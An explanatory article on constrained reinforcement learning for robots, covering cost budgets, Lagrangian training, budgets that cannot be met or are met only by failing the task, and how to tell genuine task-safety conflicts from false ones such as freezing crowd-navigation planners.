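# Infeasible cost budgets and genuine conflicts between robot task goals and safety

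## Robots, safety costs and budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a robot to do a task while keeping its unsafe behaviour under a fixed limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's controller so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more frequent. The constrained version also keeps a separate count of the harm the robot does during the task, and the limit applies to that count.

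### Rewards and charges

For example, a household robot might be asked to fetch a cup from a shelf where wine glasses stand on both sides of the cup and a jug partly blocks it. Its engineers give it a reward of 1 for handing over the cup, and a cost of 1 for every moment its arm hits the shelf or a glass and for every object that falls. The robot earns the reward but breaks a glass if it reaches straight in, and it avoids any cost but earns no reward if it never raises its arm.

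*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated home robots to find objects and pick them up. A robot incurred 1 unit of cost when, for example, it got stuck in a narrow corner, damaged fragile things next to its target, or touched dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

A policy is the rule for choosing a robot's next action from what the robot observes, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the task ends or time runs out. Reward and cost both add up over the episode, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal.

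Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction ("bring me the blue cup") and outputs robot actions. Most VLA policies for robot arms also take in readings from the robot's joints. Engineers build a VLA policy by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the approach to RT-2, which wrote out robot movements as if they were words. Most recent VLA policies have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and some commercial ones can clean homes they have never seen.

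Robots that usually complete their tasks can still cause damage along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks that scored only whether the robot reached its goal. Under the original scoring, a robot could slam a bottle into the shelf or sweep a salt shaker off the counter and still succeed. Fifteen VLA policies succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop episodes but broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. Some of the rules are strict (pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation), so some of these episodes would not bother a householder.

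Researchers also count safe successes, meaning episodes that reach the goal without breaking the safety limit. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coffee can with a bottle resting on it. A robot that moves the can to a plate makes the bottle fall, but an ordinary goal checker still records a success. They use the safe success rate as their main measure and warn against relying on the violation rate alone, because a policy can keep that rate low by rarely acting or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task.

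### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It consists of the possible states of the robot and its surroundings, the actions open to the robot, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The model also includes the range of starting situations, a reward r and a cost c for each time step, and a budget b. The problem is then:

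maximise over policies π: E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]

subject to: E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ b

Here E is the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost per episode is at most b. For the cup robot, b = 0.5 would allow an average of one unit of cost every two episodes.

A policy whose average cost is above b does not qualify, however many cups it delivers. Once a policy meets the budget, reducing its cost further has no benefit in the model. Engineers can track several kinds of harm at once, each with its own cost and budget. During training, they often discount rewards and costs that come later in the episode, then use plain totals to test the finished policy.

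In practice, the average cost is estimated from a finite number of episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each trained policy for 100 episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In some tasks a small robot must reach goals while avoiding hazardous areas, and in others a simulated body must move forward without breaking a speed limit. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps, and the budget is 25. On the speed-limit tasks, each step over the limit costs 1, so the budget allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

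### Average, episode and moment

A budget on average cost is the most common kind of safety limit in this research, but there are stricter ones. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give exact definitions, which differ in what has to stay under the limit:

- Average budget: E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ b. The average over episodes must stay within b, and a single episode may go far above it.
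- Limit on every episode: the total c₀ + c₁ + … is at most b with probability 1.
- Limit at every moment: at each time step t, the cost cₜ is at most some threshold with probability 1.

Tetteh and Fleming use a simple case to show how a limit on average cost differs from a limit on each episode's cost. A policy runs 100 episodes, with a cost of 0 in 90 of them and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. But the 10 unsafe episodes each cost four times that budget, so the policy breaks a limit of 25 per episode. It also breaks a rule that no moment may be unsafe, since a cost of 100 can only come from unsafe moments.

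A trained policy can stay under its cost budget on average and still exceed it in some episodes. The same researchers tested policies trained with constrained policy optimization on one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. Over three training runs, the average cost was 19, which is under the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 139.

If every episode has a total cost of at most 25, the average is also at most 25. A robot that follows a rule allowing no cost at any step satisfies all three kinds of limit. But a per-step limit above zero can still allow a large total, because small costs add up. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode stays within a per-step limit of 0.1 but ends with a total of 100.

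The right kind of limit depends on the harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives motor torque as a typical case for a limit at every moment, because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. It treats the distance between a self-driving car and the nearest obstacle the same way. Fan and colleagues cap contact force at 200 newtons, so a single impact of 201 newtons breaks the limit. An average budget suits minor, repeated harm, such as light bumps against a shelf. It suits the wine glasses less well, because the owner would probably care more about the evening when four of them broke than about the average.

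Engineers may also want to cap the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a cap is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost. The chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number of collisions, so meeting a budget of 0.05 collisions per episode keeps the chance of any collision at 5% or less. But keeping that chance at 5% or less does not guarantee that the robot meets the budget. A robot that collides in only 4% of its episodes, but 25 times in each of those, respects the 5% cap and averages one collision per episode, twenty times the budget.

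### Lagrangian training

Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can exactly solve a CMDP with few states and known probabilities. A robot that sees through cameras has far too many states for that, so the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget into a penalty on safety costs. Zhang and colleagues used this method for their home robots. Training repeats three steps.

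The algorithm combines reward and cost into one score, the reward minus λ times the cost. The number λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, and it sets how much each unit of cost lowers the score. Broken glasses don't affect the score when λ is 0, but with a large enough λ, one broken glass lowers the score by more than a delivered cup raises it.

The algorithm then improves the policy using that score. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so engineers can use their existing learning algorithm.

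Finally it compares the cost of recent episodes with the budget and moves λ. If the cost was above b, λ goes up, and if it was below b, λ goes down:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − b))

The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. The max keeps λ from going below zero, since a negative λ would reward the robot for collisions.

*SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and four partner institutions, applies this rule to VLA policies for a robot arm, with b = 0.2 and η = 0.05. If a batch of attempts has an average cost of 0.5, λ rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and if the average is 0.1, λ falls by 0.005. The policy practises inside a neural network that predicts video of the results of its actions, and a second network predicts contact probabilities for each attempt. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the attempt's cost. This cost is a stand-in for actual collisions, so a budget of 0.2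 does not mean one collision in five attempts.

To see how the steps interact, suppose the cup robot has only two ways to reach. The fast reach succeeds in 90% of episodes at an average cost of 3, and the slow reach succeeds in 80% at an average cost of 0.5. The budget is 1 and η is 0.03.

| Round | λ | Score of fast reach | Score of slow reach | Robot uses | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
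| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | fast | 3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.77 | slow | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.765 | 0.778 | slow | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.785 | fast | 3 | 0.09 |

The robot switches between the two reaches as λ crosses 0.04, the value at which they score the same. The best policy for the CMDP randomly chooses the fast reach in 20% of episodes and the slow one in the rest, which gives an average cost of exactly 1 and a success rate of 82%. Altman's theory allows for this deliberate randomness, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that an optimal policy may need to mix a few simpler policies to meet the budget exactly. The mixed policy meets the budget only on average, because the fast reach, used in one episode in five, still has an expected cost of 3.

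Real training also tends to oscillate. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the update responds to accumulated violations, so λ can overshoot and the policy can repeatedly exceed the budget during training. In theory, the policy should learn quickly and λ should change slowly, so that the policy has adapted to each value of λ before the next update. Some engineers add terms to the update that react to the latest violation and its trend, a technique from industrial control. In tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, neither version was consistently better, and the ranking depended on the task and the budget.

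Engineers could skip the third step and fix λ by hand, but they would have to guess the right value. If λ is too low, the policy breaks the budget, and if it is too high, the policy is overly cautious and earns little reward. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ on each task and found that the best value varied widely from task to task. The automatic update spares engineers that search. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that when the policy is a neural network, the Lagrangian method may end with a policy that does not meet even the average budget.

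The budget usually comes from convention or from an earlier policy. In Safety-Gymnasium it is commonly 25, and Zhang and colleagues set theirs at a fifth of the cost reached by a policy trained only for the task. Spoor and colleagues observe that people often pick the number without considering how restrictive it is for the task. The usual assumption, which Kushwaha and colleagues state explicitly, is that at least one policy meets the budget. Even when that is true, the policy that meets it may be one in which the robot never raises its arm.

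A policy trained this way may therefore fail the task or exceed the budget for more than one reason. Perhaps a slow, careful reach around the jug exists and training never found it, or perhaps the shelf is so crowded that no reach gets the cup out within the budget. Either case can produce a low success rate, a cost above b, or both, so these results alone may not show whether the robot could have succeeded safely.

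## Budgets that cannot be met, budgets met only by failing, and budgets that allow safe success

Whether a safe and successful policy exists depends on the robot, its surroundings and how engineers count cost, not on the training algorithm. Two numbers determine the answer for any given budget.

### Least achievable cost and cost of success

Write C for the total cost of an episode, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …. The least achievable cost, c_min, is the lowest expected cost of any policy, whether or not the robot does its task:

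c_min = minimum of E[C] over all policies

The cost of success, c_succ(σ), is the lowest expected cost of any policy that reaches a required success rate σ (sigma), which the engineers choose:

c_succ(σ) = minimum of E[C] over policies that succeed in at least a share σ of episodes

The cost of success is never below c_min, because requiring success only removes candidates from the list of policies. For the same reason it never falls as σ rises. Comparing a budget b with the two numbers gives three cases:

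- An impossible budget lies below c_min. No policy meets it.
- A task-failing budget lies at or above c_min but below c_succ(σ). Some policies meet it, and all of them succeed less often than σ.
- A compatible budget lies at or above c_succ(σ). At least one policy meets it and succeeds often enough.

Sometimes no policy achieves a success rate of σ at any cost, perhaps because the cup is on a shelf beyond the arm's reach. Then c_succ(σ) is infinite and every budget from c_min upwards counts as task-failing, even though safety does not cause the failure. Engineers can detect this case by checking whether the robot could achieve σ with an unlimited budget.

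### A hundred kitchens

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup in one of 100 kitchens, picked at random each episode. In 80 of them, the robot can reach the cup without touching anything else. In the other 20, the only route runs close to a rack of plates and has a cost of 5, one unit for each plate the arm knocks. The robot can see which kind of kitchen it is in. It can also stay where it is, which has a cost of 0 but fails the task.

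To succeed every time, the robot must take the cramped route in all 20 difficult kitchens. The average cost is (80 × 0 + 20 × 5) / 100, so c_succ(100%) = 1.0. A 90% success rate requires success in the 80 open kitchens and 10 of the difficult ones, so c_succ(90%) = 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5. Succeeding in only the open kitchens gives an 80% success rate, so c_succ(80%) = 0.

The same budget can therefore be compatible with one success rate and task-failing at another:

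| Budget b | Best success rate | Required rate 80% | Required rate 90% | Required rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | compatible | task-failing | task-failing |
| 0.3 | 86% | compatible | task-failing | task-failing |
| 0.5 | 90% | compatible | compatible | task-failing |
| 1 | 100% | compatible | compatible | compatible |

No budget in the table is impossible, because the robot can always stand still.

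### Why standing still defeats the usual test

Theorists often assume Slater's condition, which is stronger than assuming that some policy meets the budget. It requires some policy to have an expected cost below the budget by a positive margin δ (delta). *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) uses this condition for a supervisor program that picks a flight controller for a small drone before each episode.

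A robot that can stand still at zero cost has c_min = 0, so it satisfies Slater's condition at every budget above zero, with a margin equal to the whole budget. But the condition does not depend on whether the robot succeeds at its task. If all 100 kitchens were cramped, a budget of 0.1 would still satisfy it, yet within that budget the robot could take the route past the plates in only one episode in 50 and would fail the other 49.

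For a robot like this, the infeasibility test can never classify a budget as infeasible. The budgets that cause trouble are the ones the robot can meet only by failing its task, and the test classifies those as feasible.

Trained robots do find ways to fail at low cost. Zhang and colleagues put their home robots into scenes with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions, where success was close to zero for every policy. The policy trained with a cost budget tended to explore cautiously and then mostly stop moving, and its average cost was 2.20. A policy trained only for task success kept colliding with things and averaged 71.68. The budget on their ordinary object-finding task was about 2.3, so a robot that failed every episode at a cost of 2.20 would have met it. Stopping was the right thing to do in these scenes, but the cost figure would look just as good if the robot had stopped on a task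 it could have finished.

### When doing nothing has a cost

Some robots cannot avoid cost by doing nothing. A walking robot, for example, falls over if it switches off its motors. If falls count as cost, c_min is the expected cost of the policy that balances best. On flat ground this may still be zero. On rubble, if even the best policy falls in 3% of episodes, c_min is 0.03 and a budget of 0.01 falls per episode cannot be met.

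Pandit and colleagues measured the least achievable cost, c_min, for a simulated drone. In each episode, the supervisor chooses one of six controllers to bring the drone to a height of 1 metre while random forces push it about. The cost is how far the drone rises above the target. Choosing the controller with the smallest expected overshoot for each starting state and payload gives an average cost of about 0.44 centimetres, so these six controllers cannot meet a budget of 0.3 centimetres. None of them leaves the drone on the ground, and a gentler seventh controller might lower c_min.

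An episode can also begin with a violation already under way. Suppose a robot powers up with its gripper wedged against a glass and needs two moves to back out, each of which scrapes the glass at a cost of 1. If one episode in ten starts like this, c_min is at least 0.2.

For limits that must hold in every episode, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, define the smallest budget that the robot needs from each state. They charge 1 unit for each damaging step. The budget needed for action a in state s is

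k(s, a) = the largest value, over the next states s′ that a could lead to, of [damage on the way to s′ + the smallest k(s′, a′) over the next actions a′]

The formula takes the smallest value over the robot's possible actions, because the robot chooses its next action, and then assumes the worst next state that has any chance of occurring, because the robot cannot choose how its surroundings respond. An algorithm can compute k by starting with zeros everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. For the wedged gripper, k is 2, so a limit of 1 unit per episode is impossible to meet from that start.

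The worst-case cost can be much higher than the average. Suppose a person walks into the robot in 2% of episodes even when it is parked, at a cost of 1 each time. Then c_min, the lowest achievable average cost, is 0.02. But a limit that every episode must meet has to be at least 1, because the contact can happen however well the robot behaves. A rule that forbids any contact sets this limit to zero, so the robot cannot satisfy it.

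If the same person wanders through the hundred kitchens and bumps into the robot in 2% of episodes whatever the robot does, every cost in the example rises by 0.02. For a required success rate of 90%, budgets below 0.02 are impossible, budgets from 0.02 up to 0.52 are task-failing, and budgets of 0.52 or more are compatible. If engineers counted only contact caused by the robot's own movement, the original numbers would apply again, so the kind of budget depends partly on what they count.

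### The best success rate at each budget

Let S*(b) be the highest success rate of any policy with an average cost of at most b. For the hundred kitchens without the wandering person, picture a graph with the budget along the bottom and success up the side. The line starts at b = 0 at a height of 80%. It rises straight to 100% at b = 1 and stays flat from there on:

S*(b) = 80% + 20% × b for budgets from 0 to 1

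The same graph shows the cost of success, c_succ(σ), which is the budget at which the line first reaches a height of σ.

In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on training that can loosen its own limits, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove that the curve of best reachable reward against budget has the same general shape in every CMDP. It never falls as the budget grows, because a policy that meets a tight budget also meets a looser one. By convention, it is minus infinity where no policy meets the budget. It is also concave, meaning it never falls below the line segment between any two of its points.

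Concavity follows from a coin toss. Take the best policy for a budget of 0, which succeeds in 80% of kitchens, and the best for a budget of 1, which succeeds in all of them. Toss a coin before each episode to decide which one controls the robot. The average cost is 0.5 and the success rate is 90%, so S*(0.5) must be at least 90%. The same argument works for any two budgets and any CMDP. (Ding and colleagues write their limits as a floor under a useful quantity. A cost budget fits if the useful quantity is minus the cost, which reverses the direction of their curve.)

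In the kitchens the line is straight because all 20 cramped routes cost the same. Suppose 10 of them cost 2 and the other 10 cost 8. The average cost of succeeding in every kitchen is still 1.0, but the best policy uses its budget first on the kitchens whose routes cost 2. Success rises from 80% to 90% by b = 0.2, and the last 10 percentage points take the remaining 0.8.

The theorem concerns expected reward, which equals the success rate only if the robot gets 1 for each success and nothing otherwise. Many engineers add small rewards for progress, such as moving the gripper nearer to the cup, so a policy can collect reward in a kitchen where it never delivers anything. The best-reward and best-success curves then differ, though both have the shape that Ding and colleagues describe.

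Every tested policy gives a point on or below the success curve. In Zhang and colleagues' object-finding task, one policy had a success rate of 86.5% at a cost of 1.85. Apart from sampling error, c_succ(86.5%) is therefore at most 1.85, so their budget of about 2.3 was compatible with that success rate, though the way they chose the budget did not guarantee this. They also tried a budget half as large, about 1.2, and reported that so strict a limit might slightly lower success. The curve may be lower there, or training may have ended further below it.

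### The slope of the curve

The slope of S* is the amount of success the robot gives up for each unit by which engineers tighten the budget. In the kitchens, the slope is 0.2 between b = 0 and b = 1, because each extra success in a cramped kitchen adds 5 units of cost.

The slope is also the ideal value of the Lagrange multiplier λ. Ding and colleagues prove the general result, and simple arithmetic shows it for the kitchens. In a cramped kitchen, the route past the plates has a Lagrangian score of 1 − 5λ and standing still scores 0, so the two are equal when λ = 0.2. The robot always takes this route when λ is 0.1 and never takes it when λ is 0.3. A budget between 0 and 1 requires the robot to take the route in only some episodes, which can be the best choice only when λ is exactly 0.2.

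Even at λ = 0.2, every mixture scores the same, so the budget has to determine how often the robot should go past the plates. At b = 0.5, it should do so half the time. Above b = 1, the budget no longer restricts anything and the ideal λ is 0. During training, λ may behave differently because the algorithm has to find its ideal value while the policy is still changing.

Pandit and colleagues computed the ideal λ for their drone at several budgets. The drone has no success rate. It has a tracking error, and the best policy for each budget is the one with the smallest error:

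| Overshoot budget | Smallest tracking error | Ideal λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| 1.75 cm | 0.1245 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |

A policy that ignores overshoot averages about 2.0 centimetres of it, so looser budgets than that make no difference. Tightening the budget from there to 1.75 centimetres adds 0.034 of tracking error per centimetre. Between 1.75 and 0.5, the average increase is 0.134 per centimetre, about four times as much. λ is larger than these rates because it multiplies a cost that the method rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The measurements again show concavity, with tracking error rising faster as the budget approaches c_min.

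The table also gives a kind of cost of success for the drone. If its owner needs an average tracking error of 0.1245 or better, the smallest overshoot among the policies that achieve this is 1.75 centimetres, and any budget below that is task-failing for that owner.

The slope also limits how much a policy can gain by exceeding the budget. Pandit and colleagues prove that such a policy can beat the best one within the budget by at most λ for each unit of excess. A kitchen robot with a budget of 0.5 and an actual cost of 0.6 can have a success rate of at most 92%, against 90% for the best policy that keeps to the budget. A published success rate may look good partly because the policy exceeded its budget, and a reader who knows λ can subtract the most that the excess could have added.

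If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 1/δ, where δ is the distance from c_min to the budget. This is because the curve can rise by at most 1 over that distance, and a concave curve is never steeper at the end of a stretch than its average slope over that stretch. For the kitchens at b = 0.5, the bound is 2 and the true slope is 0.2. For the drone at 0.5 centimetres, the bound is about 350 and the true slope is 6.04. The bound is valid but very loose when the budget is close to c_min.

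### Limits on each episode and each kitchen

If the kitchen robot must incur zero cost in every episode, its success rate can't exceed 80%, because every success in a cramped kitchen incurs a cost of 5. The maximum stays at 80% when the limit per episode is 1, 2 or 4, and rises to 100% when the limit is 5.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that the running total of cost must not exceed at any point in an episode. They prove that the best reachable reward can jump in this way when the budget changes slightly. The coin toss no longer helps, because a policy that takes the cramped route in half of its episodes exceeds a limit of 4 in each of those episodes. They also prove that an optimal policy for an average budget can exceed a per-episode limit by any amount. If the cramped route cost 500, an average budget of 1 would still allow it in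 one of every 100 visits to those kitchens.

When the limit applies to every episode, no setting of λ lets the robot complete the task within it in the cramped kitchens. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how to choose actions for an already trained VLA policy, considers the action sequences that complete the instruction within a hard budget. Changing the weights on reward and cost makes those sequences more or less probable, but if their probability is zero, it stays zero. In a cramped kitchen with a limit of 4, no such sequence exists. In an open kitchen, the probability could also be zero if the trained policy never tries the free route, and then more training could help.

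A stricter limit can lower the reward a trained policy earns. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for a simulated car that drives in circles with a cost budget of 25. One policy earned a reward of 12.0 at an average cost of 20.5, but went over the budget in 35% of episodes. Another earned 11.3 and went over in 13%. A third went over in only about 1%, at an average cost of 2.0, and earned 10.6, which is 12% less than the first.

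Pandit and colleagues also analyse a budget on the average cost in each kitchen separately, which falls between the two extremes. With a budget of 0.5 in each kitchen, the robot can take the cramped route in one visit out of ten, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. It cannot draw on the unused budget of the open kitchens. Its success rate is 80% + 20% × 0.1 = 82%.

| Where the limit applies | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 5 |
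|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all kitchens | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Average within each kitchen | 82% | 84% | 100% |
| Every episode | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The same number can thus be a compatible budget under one rule and a task-failing budget under another.

### Which kitchens fail

An average budget over all kitchens does not determine where the failures happen. At b = 0.5, the robot could take the cramped route every time in ten of the 20 difficult kitchens and never in the other ten, or half the time in all 20. Both policies succeed in 90% of episodes at a cost of 0.5, so they are equally good under the CMDP. The households would probably notice the difference, because under the first policy ten of them always get their cup, along with some knocked plates, and the other ten never get a cup.

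When some cramped routes cost more than others, it matters which kitchens the robot serves. With ten routes at a cost of 2 and ten at 8, the best policy for a budget of 0.2 serves all the kitchens where the route costs 2 and none where it costs 8. A budget for the whole set of kitchens therefore tends to concentrate failure in the kitchens where safety is hardest to achieve.

One number for all tasks also hides which tasks are in conflict. The cost of success is 0 in 80 kitchens and 5 in the other 20. The average is 1.0, but no kitchen has that cost. An average success rate has the same weakness. A robot that succeeds in the 80 open kitchens and stands still in the 20 cramped ones scores 80%, and so does one that succeeds in 60 open kitchens and all 20 cramped ones. The first robot has done everything that a budget of zero allows. The second has an average cost of 1.0 and has failed in 20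 kitchens where a route with zero cost existed.

Results for real VLA policies vary just as much from task to task. Fan and colleagues took 58 simulated tasks on which at least three policies succeeded and, for each task, found the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. That smallest share was zero on 32 tasks. On the other 26 it was above zero, reaching at least a fifth on 15 tasks and more than half on four of those. When the task was to move an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule.

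Fan and colleagues caution that these figures do not prove that the violations are unavoidable. The lowest rate among the policies they tested is an upper limit on the lowest rate possible, and a more careful policy that nobody has trained yet might empty the drawer without violations. It is also possible that the task requires contact and the safety rule, as written, should not apply to it.

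## When a conflict between task and safety is genuine

The caution about the drawer task also applies when engineers train a policy under a cost budget, see it fail and conclude that the task conflicts with safety. Their argument needs five premises, and they usually state only the first:

1. A policy trained under a budget failed the task.
2. Training found the best policy.
3. The network and the sensors were good enough.
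4. The cost charges only for real harm.
5. The robot had enough time.

Any one of these can be false while the test results look much the same.

### Five premises, five counterexamples

The failure may be due to chance. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 45 of 50 test episodes when trained without a budget, and in 42 of 50 when trained with one. The success rates are 90% and 84%, but two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such tests.

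Training may also have ended before it produced the best policy. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to brake a simulated car in an emergency. After 50 training steps, the policy soon put the car in a state where it had not yet broken a limit but was bound to. After 10,000 steps, the car stayed within its limits for the whole run. We can learn little about the task from the first policy's failure, because a state that leads to a violation under one policy can be safe under another.

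The third premise fails if the robot cannot see what it needs to see. For example, a jug may hide a wine glass that is equally likely to stand to the left or the right of the cup. A robot that knows which side the glass is on can reach in from the other side at zero cost. A robot with a single fixed camera has to guess and knocks the glass over in half of its attempts, so each success has an average cost of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, its best success rate is 20%. The network can cause the same problem even with a good camera. If the arm blocks the view during the reach and the network uses only the current image, the policy loses track of a glass that was visible a second earlier.

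An example for the fourth premise is a robot that has to water a plant next to a power strip. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to test AI models that plan a robot's actions. An episode counts as safe if the power strip is in a designated area at the end. A robot that leaves the strip in place and waters the plant from the far side without spilling would therefore count as unsafe. A robot that soaks the strip and then moves it to the designated area would count as safe, though the researchers examine the order of actions separately. A rule that assigns a cost to any touch has a similar problem when a robot grasps a cup among fragile objects. If the robot can only reach the cup by resting a finger against a glass, every success has a cost of 1, even when no glass moves.

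The time limit is the easiest assumption to overlook, because in simulation it is often just a number in a settings file. If the robot needs 40 seconds to reach carefully around the jug for the cup and the episode ends after 30, it can either rush and hit things or run out of time, even though it could reach the cup safely in a longer episode.

### Where a conflict can come from

The counterexamples suggest that conflict can come from the learned policy, missing information, the cost definition or the time limit. The instruction, the scene and the robot's body can also make it impossible to complete the task safely, even when all five premises are true.

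| Source | Example | What removes the conflict | Does a stronger learner remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | An instruction to cut a battery open | A different instruction | No |
| The geometry of the scene | Plates beside the only route to the cup | Moving the plates | Only if the robot can move them itself |
| The robot's body | Fingers too thick for the gap between two glasses | A slimmer gripper | No |
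| Missing information | A glass hidden behind a jug | A second camera | Only if the robot can look before it reaches |
| The time limit | A 40-second reach in a 30-second episode | More time or a faster arm | Only if a quicker safe movement exists |
| The cost definition | A charge for any touch | A charge for damage only | No |
| The learned policy | A car that brakes too late after 50 training steps | More training or a better method | Yes |

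When the goal is itself the harm, the robot cannot succeed without incurring a cost. If cutting a battery has a cost of 1, every successful episode has a cost of at least 1, so a success rate of σ means an average cost of at least σ per episode, however well the robot handles the knife. Five of the 23 set-ups in *ResponsibleRobotBench* have goals of this kind, and the proper response is to refuse. Ten others contain a hazard that the robot can deal with, and the remaining eight contain no hazard.

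The watering task is one of the ten. If a robot can only pour, the power strip is too close to the plant for it to water safely, so the conflict seems to come from the scene. A robot that can also pick up the strip moves it first and then waters the plant. Many conflicts that seem to come from a room's layout are like this, because they depend on whether the robot can rearrange the room.

Recognising the hazard does not by itself remove such a conflict. In one of the benchmark's cutting tasks, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, identified the danger to a person in all 100 episodes, but it never asked for help and every episode ended unsafely. The benchmark classes cutting fruit near a person's hand as a task a robot can complete safely, so the planner was at fault.

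### The freezing robot

Robots that move through crowds are a well-known example of a false conflict between task and safety. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that classify every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), gives the full explanation.

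Such a planner first predicts where each person will walk and then searches for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. Predictions become less certain further into the future, so the area each person might occupy grows until the areas together cover the floor. Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise.

Trautman shows that even perfect predictions would not be enough. A planner that knows exactly where all n people will walk still has to find a path that avoids them on a floor of fixed size. Each additional person leaves less free space, so the cost of the best remaining path rises with n, without any upper bound. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour.

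The mistake is to treat the n paths as fixed, because people make room for each other. Overhead recordings in the thesis show a group walking abreast that spreads out to let somebody through from the opposite direction. A planner that predicts each person's path without regard to the robot never predicts such a gap, although the real crowd would have let the robot through. In the terms of a constrained Markov decision process, the planner has the wrong probabilities for what happens after each action, so it overestimates the cost of success.

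Trautman's cooperative model predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

The factor ψ (psi) makes collisions improbable. For every pair of walkers and every time step, it includes a term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 when two walkers are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. Combinations of paths in which two walkers collide lose almost all their probability, while those in which the robot and a pedestrian each step aside a little keep most of it. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation.

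Trautman considered a simpler model in which everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected it because the robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot starts by expecting cooperation. If a person keeps walking straight, the observations gradually outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around the person.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs over about three months. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. An operator pressed an emergency stop if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe, so the safety figures measure near misses and stand-offs.

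| Controller | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative model | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative model with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
| Human operator with remote control | 85 | none, by design |

The planner that predicted people separately often crept along the walls and got into trouble there. A fifth controller drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it rated as safe. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators and the cooperative planners took the same robot through denser crowds, so the controller's stopping does not show a genuine conflict between task and safety. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed and people found the robot extremely hard to steer, so at that density the conflict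 may be real for this robot. The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people behaved around it.

Later researchers have questioned how far robots can rely on cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue that a robot can run into trouble with just one pedestrian, at a doorway wide enough for both. The planner in their simulated example models cooperation, but it measures in open space how willing the person is to step aside and assumes that this willingness stays the same at the door. It then predicts that the person will rush through the gap and plans an equally aggressive path. When the model lets the person's willingness change as the two approach the door, they pass through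 side by side.

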